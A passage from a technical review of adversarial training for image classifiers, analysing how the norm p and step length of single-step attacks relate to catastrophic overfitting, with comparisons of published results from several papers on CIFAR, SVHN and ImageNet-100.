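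Raising r moves weight towards the larger coordinates, so A(r) never falls as r rises. Its derivative is the weighted variance of ln|g_i|, which cannot be negative. For q between 1 and 2, 2q − 2 is at most q, so the right-hand side is zero or positive and the cosine does not fall as q rises. Since q falls as p rises, the angle grows as p goes from 2 to infinity, unless all the non-zero coordinates have the same absolute value, in which case the angle is zero for every p in this range.

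Mehouachi and Jabari leave norms below p = 2 to future work, but the same derivative also gives the direction of change there. When q is above 2, 2q − 2 is larger than q, so the right-hand side is zero or negative. The cosine therefore falls as p drops from 2 towards 1, and the angle grows again. The table gives results for the example gradient and for a normal gradient with 3,072 coordinates.

| p | Cosine, example gradient | Angle | Cosine, normal gradient | Angle |
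|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.717 | 44° | 0.80 | 37° |
| 32 | 0.736 | 43° | 0.82 | 35° |
| 4 | 0.890 | 27° | 0.93 | 22° |
| 2 | 1 | 0° | 1 | 0° |
| 1.5 | 0.973 | 13° | 0.92 | 23° |
| 1 | 0.956 | 17° | 0.07 | 86° |

Going from infinity to 32 turns the perturbation by less than two degrees in either case.

### Concentration has opposite effects under l1 and l-infinity

The l1 step changes only the largest coordinate. Its dot product with the gradient is ε‖g‖_∞ and its length is ε, so

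cos θ_1 = ‖g‖_∞ / ‖g‖₂

In the example, the largest coordinate is 8 and the gradient's length is 8.367, so the cosine is 0.956. For a gradient with 3,072 normally distributed coordinates, the largest absolute value is typically about 3.7 standard deviations and the length is about 55. The cosine is then about 0.07, so the l1 step is almost at right angles to the gradient.

When the gradient is concentrated in fewer coordinates, the l-infinity step aligns with it less closely and the l1 step more closely. If all 3,072 coordinates have the same absolute value, the l-infinity cosine is 1 and the l1 cosine is 1/√3,072, or 0.018. If one coordinate dominates and the others are small but not zero, the l-infinity cosine is close to 0.018 and the l1 cosine is close to 1. The l1 cosine is never below 1/√PR1, so when PR1 is near 1, the l1 step must point almost along the gradient.

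Lowering p reduces the angle only until p = 2, which limits what one can conclude from the monotonicity result. Below p = 2, the perturbation turns away from the gradient towards the axis of the gradient's largest coordinate, and how far it turns depends on how concentrated the gradient is. Better alignment is therefore a reason to lower p towards 2, but not below it.

### The entropy gap

Computing the cosine for a given p is easy, but finding the p that gives a desired cosine requires a numerical search. Mehouachi and Jabari avoid the search with an approximation near p = ∞, which they use to set p for each image. It starts from each coordinate's share of the l1 norm, ρ_i = |g_i| / ‖g‖₁, and two averages of the negative logarithms of these shares:

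H = −Σ ρ_i ln ρ_i

H_m = −(1/d) Σ ln ρ_i

H is the Shannon entropy, which weights each logarithm by its share, while H_m weights all coordinates equally. The entropy gap, H_m − H, is zero if all shares are equal, because both averages are then ln d. Otherwise H is below ln d and H_m is above it, so the gap is positive.

The gap is also the slope of ln cos θ_p at q = 1. There the derivative is A(1) − A(0), the average of ln|g_i| weighted by the shares minus its plain average, and this difference is H_m − H. For small q − 1, therefore,

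cos θ_p ≈ √(PR1/d) · (1 + (q − 1)(H_m − H))

The example gradient has shares of 8/12, 2/12, 1/12 and 1/12, so H is 0.983, H_m is 1.792 and the gap H_m − H is 0.809. At p = 4, where q − 1 is 1/3, the approximation gives a cosine of 0.717 × 1.270 = 0.910, compared with the exact value of 0.890. At p = 32, the approximate and exact values are both 0.736. At p = 2, the approximation gives 1.30, which is impossible because a cosine cannot exceed 1.

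The error can be large even at p = 4. A high-dimensional gradient with normally distributed entries has a gap of ln 2, or 0.693, so the approximation gives a cosine of 0.98 (an angle of 11 degrees), while the exact value is 0.93 (22 degrees). Coordinates near zero can make the error larger. Changing the last entry of the example gradient from 1 to 0.01 raises the gap to 2.09, and the approximation at p = 4 becomes 1.12, while the exact cosine is 0.912. If an entry is exactly zero, the gap is infinite unless the code adds a small constant to each coordinate. The exact formula is the better choice at a moderate p, and it takes only a few sums over the same gradient.

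PR1 and the entropy gap also measure concentration differently. Mehouachi and Jabari associate the concentration of gradients during a collapse with a fall in both, yet a gradient with equal coordinates has the highest possible PR1 and a gap of zero. PR1 depends mainly on the large coordinates, whereas a few very small ones can dominate the gap. The gradient (1, 1, 1, 0.01) has a PR1 of 3.02 and a gap of 1.14. The example gradient is more concentrated according to its PR1 of 2.06, but its gap is smaller, at 0.81. A falling gap alone is therefore not evidence that a gradient has become more concentrated.

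### Gradient alignment and the FGSM–PGD cosine

Papers on catastrophic overfitting report two other cosines that are easy to mistake for this one. Gradient alignment, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion defined in 2020, compares the input gradients at two nearby points:

average over (x, y) and η of cos( ∇L(x, y), ∇L(x + η, y) )

Here ∇L is the input gradient, and η is a random point in the l-infinity ball of radius ε. Gradient alignment is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the ball and close to 0 if the gradients at the two points are nearly at right angles. In their FGSM run on CIFAR-10, it was about 0.85 before training began. During the collapse, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

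Gradient alignment and the perturbation-gradient cosine can take very different values for the same network. For a linear loss with gradient (8, −2, 1, 1), gradient alignment is 1, but the cosine between the FGSM perturbation and the gradient is 0.717. Under l2, the perturbation-gradient cosine is 1 by construction, even if the gradient points in a completely different direction a short distance away. A cosine of 1 is therefore not evidence that a single l2 step finds the worst perturbation.

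A wide angle cannot cause catastrophic overfitting on its own, because in a linear model the single step finds the worst perturbation in the ball at any angle. If the angle contributes to the collapse, it does so only in combination with a loss that curves within the ball. Mehouachi and Jabari hypothesize that concentrated gradients become dangerous under an l-infinity limit, because the FGSM step then points far from the gradient and multi-step attacks can exploit the difference. The geometry is consistent with this hypothesis but does not establish it.

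The other cosine compares the FGSM perturbation with the one PGD, a stronger attack, finds for the same image, so computing it requires running PGD. For the linear loss above, PGD ends at the same corner as FGSM, so this cosine is also 1. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, it dropped together with gradient alignment. Pan measured it every 50 batches in three FGSM runs and found a more gradual decline, from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, before accuracy under PGD fell. Measuring once per epoch misses this decline.

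## Setting the radius so that norms can be compared

Researchers who compare norms often keep the radius at 8/255 and change only p. Lowering p then shortens the perturbation as well as turning it towards the gradient. For an image with thousands of coordinates, the length changes far more than the direction, and a shorter single step is less likely to cause catastrophic overfitting even if its direction stays the same.

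### How p determines the length

The formula for the single step gives a length of

‖δ‖₂ = ε · √(Σ|g_i|^(2q−2)) / (Σ|g_i|^q)^(1/p)

For p of at least 2, the l^2 length of an l^p step with radius ε lies between ε and ε · d^(1/2 − 1/p). It is close to ε when almost all of the gradient is in one coordinate, and it reaches the upper limit when all gradient coordinates have the same absolute value. An FGSM step has length ε√d if no gradient coordinate is zero, so the l^p step is at most d^(−1/p) times as long. For p below 2, the length of the l^p step is at most ε.

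With the example gradient (8, −2, 1, 1) and a radius of 1, the step has length 2 for l-infinity, 1.29 for p = 4 and 1 for l2. The differences are much greater for a CIFAR-10 image. The table gives the upper limit for d = 3,072, followed by values for a normally distributed gradient at a radius of 8/255. The "equal-length FGSM step" is the step size at which an FGSM step would have the same length as the l^p step.

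| p | Greatest length relative to FGSM | Length | Equal-length FGSM step | Largest coordinate | Radius that would match FGSM's length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1 | 1.74 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| 32 | 0.78 | 1.34 | 6.1/255 | 6.5/255 | 10.4/255 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 1.03 | 4.7/255 | 5.4/255 | 13.5/255 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 1.0/255 | 1.7/255 | 63.5/255 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.14/255 | 0.53/255 | 443/255 |

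Switching from l-infinity to p = 4 raises the cosine between the perturbation and the gradient by 16% and cuts the perturbation's length by 87%. The p = 4 step changes each colour value by at most about 1.7 of its 255 levels, while an l-infinity test attack at the same nominal radius can change every value by 8 levels.

A given p also shortens the step more for larger images. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution has 150,528 coordinates, so the step is at most 0.69 times as long as the FGSM step at p = 32 and at most 0.05 times as long at p = 4.

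Mehouachi and Jabari give the same upper limit but interpret it as a reduction in dimension. They equate d^(1/2 − 1/p) with the square root of an "effective dimension", which would be about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image at p = 4. An FGSM step that changed only 55 coordinates would have the same length as the longest p = 4 step, but the p = 4 step changes every coordinate with a non-zero gradient, most of them by similar amounts. The reduction is in length, so choosing p to match an effective dimension amounts to choosing the perturbation's maximum length.

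### Why longer single steps are riskier

A single step relies on the straight-line estimate of the loss. The next term in the expansion shows how the error of that estimate grows:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the Hessian. The last term is at most ½‖H‖ times the squared length of δ. Doubling the length doubles the predicted gain but quadruples this limit on the error, so the error can become twice as large relative to the gain.

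ReLU networks are not twice differentiable everywhere, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the error directly. They took FGSM perturbations at radius 8/255 and set different fractions of the coordinates to zero, which shortened the perturbations without changing their l-infinity norm. Over 512 test images, the error depended strongly on length for both an ordinarily trained network and one trained with PGD. When they replaced the FGSM corner with random corners of the l-infinity ball, the error again grew with length, but it was much smaller than for FGSM at equal length. The error therefore also depends on direction, because a network can curve more along some directions than others.

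Long perturbations are dangerous when the attack computes them from a single gradient, not when it finds them in many steps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks with ten-step PGD but moved each final perturbation to a corner of the ball, which gave it the full FGSM length. These networks did not collapse, and they reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD-50-10, against 50.48% for networks trained with ordinary ten-step PGD.

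### Shortening FGSM without turning it

Wong and colleagues had suggested that a random start prevents collapse by giving the network more varied perturbations. The experiment with corners counts against this explanation, since PGD training needed no perturbations from the interior of the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed instead that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter. For a random starting point in the l-infinity ball, a sign step of size α and clipping back into the ball, they proved that

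expected length ≤ √d · √( −α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3 )

The bound is nearly exact for images because they have many coordinates. It rises from 0.58 ε√d with no step to ε√d with a step of 2ε, which pushes every coordinate to its limit. At the step size that Wong and colleagues recommended, 1.25ε, the bound is 0.89 ε√d. About 62% of the coordinates then end at the full ε, and the others end between 0.25ε and ε. With ε = 8/255, this perturbation is about as long as an FGSM perturbation with a step of 7/255.

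If length explains the benefit, then FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness should do equally well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this on CIFAR-10 with five seeds for each method. All accuracies are under PGD-50-10 at radius 8/255:

| Training attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM, step 8/255 | 36.35% |
| FGSM, step 7/255 | 45.35% |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 45.60% |

The shorter step points in the same direction as full FGSM, so the two differ only in length. The random start also rotates the perturbation away from the sign vector, by about 15 degrees if the starting point does not affect the gradient's signs, but the rotation brought almost no further benefit.

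All three results used early stopping, which keeps the weights from before a collapse. They therefore measure the best network each method produced during training, and training with a step of 7/255 could still collapse if it continued. Without early stopping, FGSM in the same paper worked only up to a radius of 6/255 when the step equalled the radius.

Longer training lowers the limit further. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained a similar network for 200 epochs with eight FGSM step sizes and tested the final weights at 8/255. Robust accuracy was 36.38% with a step of 5/255 but 0.11% with 6/255. The average lengths of these steps were 1.03 and 1.25, so the greatest safe length for a sign step in this setting was between those values. Very short steps also avoided collapse but gave less protection, with robust accuracy of only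 20.13% for a step of 1/255.

If only the length of the step mattered, these runs suggest that l^p training at radius 8/255 would start to collapse somewhere between p = 16 and p = 32. According to the first table, the p = 16 step is as long as an FGSM step of 4.7/255, which is inside the safe range, while the p = 32 step is as long as one of 6.1/255, which is outside it. In Mehouachi and Jabari's runs with a fixed norm on CIFAR-10, collapse also set in between about p = 16 and p = 32, but they used a different network, optimizer and number of epochs, so the close agreement may be partly luck. Stability at p = 16 is not evidence that the direction of the step helped, because FGSM can be stable at the same length.

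### Single-step l2 training can also collapse

Mehouachi and Jabari describe l2 training as resistant to catastrophic overfitting, but the perturbations in their stable l2 run were very short. An FGSM perturbation of the same l2 length would have a step of less than 0.6/255, and FGSM training with a step that small would not be expected to cause catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 either.

Single-step l2 training does collapse at larger radii. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) report in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* that it collapses on unmodified CIFAR-10 at a radius of around 2. They also made it collapse at 1.5 by altering the images, although training on the original images did not collapse at that radius.

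Their method adds a fixed pattern to every image of a class:

x̃ = x + β · v(y)

Here v(y) is the unit-norm pattern for class y, and β sets its strength. The ten patterns consist of smooth, low-frequency waves, which overlap with the content of natural images. A network can learn to recognize these patterns much more easily than the objects in the photographs, but an attack can hide a pattern if the attack's radius is large enough relative to β.

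In their l-infinity experiments at radii of 4/255 and 6/255, FGSM training was stable on the original images. When β was much smaller than the radius, the network did not use the patterns and training stayed stable. When β was much larger, the network could classify robustly from the patterns alone. When β was close to the radius, the patterns were enough to classify unaltered images but not attacked ones, and robust accuracy fell to zero.

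Under l2, training also collapsed at a radius of 1.5 when β was close to the radius. At a radius of 1.0, none of the strengths tested caused a collapse. So a perturbation in the direction of the gradient can still lead to collapse on altered data if it is long enough.

The added patterns correlate perfectly with the classes, unlike features of natural images, so the experiment cannot show how likely a collapse is at 1.5 on other datasets. It also used only three seeds, and a stronger or better-chosen pattern might still cause a collapse at 1.0. These objections do not apply to the result on unmodified images, but "around 2" is only a rough estimate.

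The l2 radius of 1.5 allows a rough comparison of directions at equal length because, as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues point out, an l-infinity radius of 7/255 gives FGSM a length of 1.52. They used the same architecture and 30-epoch schedule as Andriushchenko and Flammarion, whose FGSM runs had stopped working reliably by 7/255. On unmodified CIFAR-10, training with the l2 step was stable at almost the same length. If FGSM fails at a length between 1.30 and 1.52, and l2 training fails at about 2, a step along the gradient can be roughly a third to a half longer before training collapses. That would be a real effect of direction, but small compared with the fourteenfold difference in length between Mehouachi and Jabari's two runs.

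### A matched-length control

A direct test would train networks with both directions at both lengths. Besides FGSM and the l^p step, it needs two further perturbations. One is FGSM shortened to the length of the l^p step:

δ = sign(g) · ‖δ_p‖₂ / √d

The other is the l^p step stretched to the length of FGSM:

δ = δ_p · ε√d / ‖δ_p‖₂

where δ_p is the l^p step at radius ε and d counts only the non-zero gradient coordinates. If the shortened FGSM step is as stable as the l^p step and the stretched l^p step collapses like FGSM, length explains the difference. If the shortened FGSM step still collapses, or the stretched l^p step does not, then direction has an effect of its own.

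In a related control, Mehouachi and Jabari replaced the adaptive l^p step with FGSM in a training recipe that also used a noisy start and a penalty on changes in the network's output. One of three FGSM runs collapsed, and none of the l^p runs did. But both steps had a radius of 8/255, so the l^p step was shorter as well as closer to the gradient.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli did match lengths, but for a different set of directions. They computed random-start perturbations with several step sizes α and scaled each one to the length of the FGSM perturbation. A smaller α leaves the perturbation closer to its random starting point and further from the sign vector. The angles in the table below follow from the clipping rule, assuming the starting point does not affect the gradient's signs. The other columns give accuracy under PGD-50-10 for the final weights and for the best weights saved during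 training.

| α before stretching | Angle to the sign vector | Final, radius 8/255 | Best, radius 8/255 | Final, radius 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25ε | 67° | 34.23% | 34.05% | 19.19% |
| 0.5ε | 49° | 36.36% | 40.94% | 18.96% |
| 0.75ε | 34° | 36.40% | 43.80% | 0.04% |
| ε | 23° | 10.09% | 45.35% | 0% |
| FGSM | 0° | 0% | 40.46% | 0% |

At a given radius, all the perturbations have the same length, so length cannot explain why some runs collapsed and others did not. But length still matters when the direction is fixed. In the same study, with α = ε and a radius of 8/255, the ordinary random-start perturbation did not cause a collapse, but stretching it by about 22% did. At 12/255, where all the perturbations are 50% longer, they had to point further from the sign vector to avoid collapse.

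A random start turns the perturbation towards random noise, whereas a lower p turns it towards the gradient. With α = 0.75ε, the random-start perturbation is more stable than FGSM even though it is less aligned with the gradient (for a normally distributed gradient, its cosine is about 0.66, compared with 0.80 for FGSM). Stability therefore requires neither better alignment, though that may still help, nor a shorter step. When Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli left out the clipping, random-start perturbations were about 15% longer than FGSM's, and training remained stable at 8/255.

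Random starts are a further complication because they change an image's perturbation from one epoch to the next, even if the network stays the same. A control that uses the l^p direction would avoid this, since the l^p step is deterministic. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli listed as a question for future work how a perturbation's direction relates to its greatest safe length.

Lengthening an l^p step in code only requires raising its radius ε, because the formula is proportional to ε. The last column of the first table gives the radius for a normally distributed CIFAR-10 gradient. But the lengths should match for each image, not just on average. Otherwise, images with more concentrated gradients would get shorter l^p steps, and the effect of the shorter length would look like an effect of direction.

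The stretched step also leaves the l-infinity ball. At p = 4 and a length of 1.74, the largest coordinate is about 13.8/255, and nearly half the coordinates exceed 8/255. Clipping them to 8/255 would shorten the step and turn it back towards the sign vector, which would undo the control. It is better to leave them unclipped, except to keep colour values valid, and to test every network with the same attacks.

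A comparison at only one length can easily be uninformative. For example, the p = 4 step at radius 8/255 is as long as an FGSM step of 1/255, and both will probably be stable. It would be more informative to train with a range of lengths for each direction and find the greatest length that avoids a collapse. Each combination of direction and length needs several seeds and a fixed number of epochs without early stopping. Robust accuracy should be measured using PGD with at least ten steps, because a weaker attack can miss a collapse. In Pan's FGSM runs, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% during the collapse, but with steps of 2/255 that attack could not reach the edge of the 8/255 ball from the original image.

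The safe length also depends on the images. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) divided the CIFAR-10 training images into subsets by the length of their input gradients and trained a separate network on each for the same number of iterations. As the step size grew, the networks trained on the subsets with the longest gradients collapsed first. The length of the gradient does not affect the length of a sign step, so the difference must come from the images and the loss around them. A threshold measured on one dataset may therefore not hold on another.

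### Reporting radius, length and largest coordinate

The radius alone says little about a perturbation unless p is 2 or infinity. Two more numbers make runs with different norms comparable. The length determines how large the second-order error can be, and the largest coordinate shows whether the perturbation stays inside the l-infinity ball that the test attack uses. The following procedure needs no additional gradients:

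1. State p, the radius and the scale of the colour values. If the code standardizes its inputs, convert the perturbation back to the 0-to-1 scale first.
2. Compute each perturbation as the training loop uses it, after clipping to valid colours. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli measured an average length of 1.67 for FGSM at 8/255, slightly below the theoretical 1.74, and such clipping is a likely reason.
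3. Record the length and the largest absolute coordinate for each image, and report the mean and the 5th and 95th percentiles. If p varies between images, report its distribution too.
4. Divide the mean length by √d to get the equal-length FGSM step, which readers can compare with published FGSM results on the same dataset.
5. Repeat the measurement during training, because the length of an l^p step changes as the gradient becomes more or less concentrated.

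For a normally distributed gradient, a p = 4 perturbation at radius 8/255 would have a length of 0.22, the same as an FGSM step of 1.0/255, and a largest coordinate of 1.7/255. At radius 63.5/255, it would have a length of 1.74 and a largest coordinate of 13.8/255. This second perturbation is as long as an FGSM step of 8/255, although its radius is much larger.

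## Training with one fixed norm

The simplest way to use the l^p step is to choose p before training and keep it for every image. When the network has to withstand l-infinity attacks, p can be set to any value that gives good robustness. Training against attacks that change a few pixels by a lot requires the l1 or l0 norm, and single-step training runs into different problems there.

### Sweeps between l2 and l-infinity

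Mehouachi and Jabari trained networks with several fixed values of p on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, always at a radius of 8/255. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain photographs of the same size, in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographed house-number digits. They used WideResNet-28-10, a wide 28-layer network, for CIFAR and the smaller PreAct ResNet-18 for SVHN. Each run lasted 30 epochs and used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.0005 and batches of 128 images. They tested the networks with 50-step PGD under l-infinity.

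Training with p = 2 or p = 4 was stable, but accuracy under PGD was only 20% to 40%. Robustness improved as p rose, until training collapsed. On CIFAR-10, the best values of p were about 16 to 32, just below the point of collapse. Training on CIFAR-100 failed from p = 16, while training on SVHN remained stable at higher values than on CIFAR-10. Above the stable range for each dataset, a finite p delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

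The best fixed p is therefore just below the worst values, at which the model loses nearly all its robustness. Setting p slightly below the best value also reduces robustness, but by less.

The experiments on the two CIFAR datasets used the same image size, architecture and optimizer, so the difference between their limits must come from the data. Mehouachi and Jabari attribute it to the complexity of the dataset. Another possible reason is that CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10. The SVHN result is harder to interpret because the network changed too. SVHN is not safer in general. When Mehouachi and Jabari trained the same type of network on SVHN using FGSM with a random start, it collapsed at a radius of 6/255, where the same method still worked on both CIFAR datasets.

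They conclude that no fixed p can solve the problem, and therefore argue for adapting p to each image. Their sweeps support this conclusion only for a radius of 8/255. Because the radius was fixed, every reduction in p also shortened the perturbation, and they did not test a low p with a larger radius.

### Why a low p gives weak l-infinity robustness

Training at p = 4 uses only perturbations from a small part of the l-infinity ball available to the test attack. The table gives three measures of this mismatch for a CIFAR-10 image. The second column is the l^p norm of a full FGSM perturbation. The training attack could reach that perturbation only if this norm were at most ε. The last two columns assume a normally distributed gradient.

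| p | l^p norm of the FGSM perturbation | Predicted gain relative to FGSM | FGSM step with the same predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.3ε | 79% | 6.3/255 |
| 16 | 1.7ε | 62% | 4.9/255 |
| 4 | 7.4ε | 15% | 1.2/255 |
| 2 | 55ε | 2.3% | 0.18/255 |

In Lyu and colleagues' approximation, l^p training penalizes ε‖g‖_q, whereas resisting an l-infinity attack requires a small ε‖g‖₁. At p = 4, the penalty is only 15% of the l-infinity penalty. Training then only weakly discourages a large l1 norm of the gradient, so a test attack that changes every colour value by 8 levels can still raise the loss greatly.

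The result for p = 4 is roughly what the step's length would predict, since an FGSM step of the same length, 1/255, gave about 20% in Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's runs. The result for p = 2 is more surprising, because that step is only about a seventh as long, yet Mehouachi and Jabari quote the same range of 20% to 40% for both norms. Either a step along the gradient protects much better for its length, or the different network and training schedule explain the result.

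Accuracy against l2 attacks hardly depended on p in the CIFAR-10 runs. But these attacks had a radius of only 8/255, or about 0.031 in l2 distance, which is too small to distinguish a strongly robust network from a weakly robust one.

### The steepest step under l1

An l1 limit describes an attacker who can make large changes to an image, but only in a few places. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) used a radius of 12 on CIFAR-10, enough to switch twelve colour values from 0 to 1. The single-step l1 formula would change one colour value by all 12 units, but valid values only range from 0 to 1.

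Croce and Hein derived the exact step for the l1 ball and the colour range together:

1. Sort the coordinates by the absolute value of their gradient, largest first.
2. Move the first one in the direction of its gradient's sign until it reaches 0 or 1.
3. Continue down the list until the total change reaches ε. The last coordinate gets whatever is left of the budget.

If the colour values are uniformly random, a coordinate can move by 0.5 on average before it reaches its limit, so an l1 attack with a radius of 12 can change about 24.7 of the 3,072 coordinates. This sparse step has a length of about 2.8, well above the 1.74 of FGSM at 8/255.

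A multi-step attack that changed so few coordinates at a time would make slow progress. SLIDE, an attack that Tramèr and Boneh introduced in 2019, instead moves a fixed number K of coordinates by the same amount in every step:

δ_i ← δ_i + (α/K) · sign(g_i) for the K coordinates with the largest |g_i|

It then projects δ back onto the l1 ball. By default K is 1% of the coordinates, or 31 for a CIFAR-10 image, and Croce and Hein used a step size α of 3.06. Each step therefore changes 31 colour values by about 25 levels each. Applying this "top-k" rule once gives a single-step l1 attack.

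### A collapse with ten attack steps

Catastrophic overfitting usually occurs in single-step training, but Croce and Hein also saw it in multi-step l1 training. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against ten-step SLIDE at radius 12 and tested it with both SLIDE and 100-step l1-APGD, a stronger attack they developed. At first the network was robust to both. Around the 4,000th weight update, accuracy under l1-APGD fell close to 0%, while accuracy under SLIDE stayed high.

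Training can therefore still collapse with a ten-step attack if all ten steps search in the same narrow way. Croce and Hein had no final explanation, but they suspected that SLIDE changes nearly the same number of coordinates in every perturbation, so the network never trains on the rest of the l1 ball.

Raising K from 1% to 5% of the coordinates prevented the collapse, but robust accuracy ended at only about 50%. Training with ten steps of l1-APGD also prevented it, and gave 60.3% robust accuracy under l1-AutoAttack, a set of complementary attacks including one without gradients, and 59.7% under the worst case of several other attacks. l1-APGD starts with many coordinates per step, then adjusts the number based on the best perturbation found so far for that image. It also projects exactly onto the part of the l1 ball with valid colours. Earlier attacks projected onto the ball first and then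 clipped the colours, which wastes part of the budget.

The best number of coordinates also depends on the network. Croce and Hein attacked twelve trained networks using SLIDE with five values of K, from 0.1% to 10%. The default of 1% was strongest against eight of them, 3% against three, and 0.1% against one. A fixed K is one more setting to tune, and a network can learn to exploit a poor choice.

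### Fast-EG-l1

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, traced the problem to the top-k rule, which strongly favours sparse perturbations. A network can overfit to these and remain vulnerable to perturbations that spread the same l1 budget over more coordinates. Jiang and colleagues also found l1 training more prone to catastrophic overfitting than l2 or l-infinity training. Lowering p therefore does not always reduce the risk, which rises again near p = 1.

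Their method, Fast-EG-l1, keeps the l1 limit but takes the direction of its single step from l2:

δ ← Π( δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂ )

Here Π is the projection onto an l1 ball, which subtracts the same amount from the size of every entry and sets any size that would become negative to zero. For the example gradient (8, −2, 1, 1) and a budget of 1, the l2 step is (0.956, −0.239, 0.120, 0.120), whose l1 norm is 1.434. The projection subtracts 0.109 from each size, which gives (0.848, −0.130, 0.011, 0.011). The exact l1 step would be (1, 0, 0, 0). The Fast-EG-l1 step changes all four coordinates instead of one, and its predicted gain is 12% lower than that of the exact step.

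Jiang and colleagues set the step size α to √ε and doubled the l1 radius during training. For a test radius ε of 12, α is 3.46 and the training radius is 24. With a normally distributed CIFAR-10 gradient and no random start, about 770 coordinates stay non-zero after the projection, compared with 31 in a SLIDE step. The number varies with the image, since a more concentrated gradient leaves fewer entries above the threshold.

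The table gives training time on CIFAR-10 and accuracy under AutoAttack. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection. N-FGSM is a single-step method that starts from stronger noise, and NuAT penalizes changes in the network's output under attack.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, radius 12 | Hours | CIFAR-100, radius 6 | ImageNet-100, radius 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD, multi-step | 55.77% | 2.58 | 42.18% | – |
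| Fast-EG-l1 | 50.27% | 0.67 | 38.03% | 46.74% |
| NuAT | 48.35% | 1.01 | 36.46% | 45.82% |
| N-FGSM | 44.21% | 0.65 | 35.79% | 30.28% |
| FGSM with random start | 36.29% | 0.76 | 33.23% | 36.64% |

Fast-EG-l1 was the most robust of the fast methods on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it came within 5.5 percentage points of multi-step training in about a quarter of the time. NuAT was almost as robust as Fast-EG-l1 but took 1.5 times as long.

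The enlarged radius matters as much as the new direction. When Jiang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with the test radius, robust accuracy was only 38.15%, barely better than FGSM with a random start. It rose to 48.85% at 1.5 times the radius and 50.27% at twice the radius, then fell to 48.10% at three times. Accuracy on unaltered images was highest at 1.5 times the radius, at 78.35%, and dropped to 70.05% at three times.

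These experiments do not separate the effects of sparsity and step length, because spreading a fixed l1 budget over more coordinates always shortens the perturbation. Raising K from 1% to 5% makes each SLIDE step less than half as long. Even with its doubled radius, the Fast-EG-l1 step is about 1.1 long for a normally distributed gradient, compared with 2.8 for the exact l1 step at radius 12. Jiang and colleagues' diagnosis is plausible, and Croce and Hein's results fit it, but a shorter step could account for part of the stability.

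### Single-step training under l0

An l0 limit restricts only the number of pixels that an attacker changes, not how much each one changes. This count is not a true norm, because doubling a perturbation does not double the count. The set of allowed perturbations is also not convex, since the average of two perturbations that each change 20 pixels can change 40. The l^p formula does not cover this case, and an attack has to find which pixels to change as well as which colours to give them.

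Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) were the first to study single-step training under an l0 limit, in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations*. They trained PreAct ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 against Sparse-PGD, a version of PGD for l0 limits, and tested them with Sparse-AutoAttack, which could change up to 20 of the 1,024 pixels. Robust accuracy was 36.2% with twenty-step training and 0.0% with single-step training.

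When training failed, Zhong and colleagues saw accuracy on unaltered images swing widely throughout, even near the end, a different pattern from the sudden collapse known from l-infinity training. A random start did not help. Networks also classified the attacked training images more accurately than the unaltered ones, so the perturbations were making the images easier to classify.

Remedies developed for other norms also mostly failed. Zhong and colleagues tuned eight of them for the l0 setting. Four ended at 0.0%, including GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's penalty on low gradient alignment. Three reached between 0.1% and 14.1%, and only NuAT worked reasonably well, at 51.9%.

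### Poor pixel choices and a rougher loss

Under l-infinity, a collapsed network often misclassifies an image when the FGSM perturbation is scaled down, because the full step overshoots the region of high loss. Zhong and colleagues tested whether this also happens under l0. They took a network trained with single-step attacks on 20 pixels and multiplied each single-step perturbation by a factor between 0 and 1. Accuracy was 77.5% without a perturbation, 69.1% at a factor of 0.2, and 90.4% at full size. Scaling down uncovered a few errors, but far too few to explain the 0.0% accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack.

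The single-step attack changed the wrong pixels. Zhong and colleagues found that it chose almost entirely different pixels from Sparse-AutoAttack. The poor choices were not merely a symptom of a collapse, because the comparison used networks trained with twenty steps. Remedies that act on the step size or the noise did so little because adjusting the size of the changes cannot correct the choice of pixels.

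Allowing more pixels during training made the attack more likely to include the right ones, but it also made the images much harder to learn from. With 120 pixels instead of 20, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 77.5% to 32.5%, and accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack was still 0.0%.

The second part of the explanation concerns the loss as a function of the network's weights. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be two nearby settings of the weights, and δ₁ and δ₂ the worst perturbations for them. Zhong and colleagues proved that the gradients of the adversarial loss at the two settings can differ by at most

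A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + C

where A, B and C are constants that depend on how smoothly the network's outputs vary. The first term vanishes as the two settings approach each other, but the others need not. A tiny weight update can make a different perturbation the worst one, and the training gradient then jumps.

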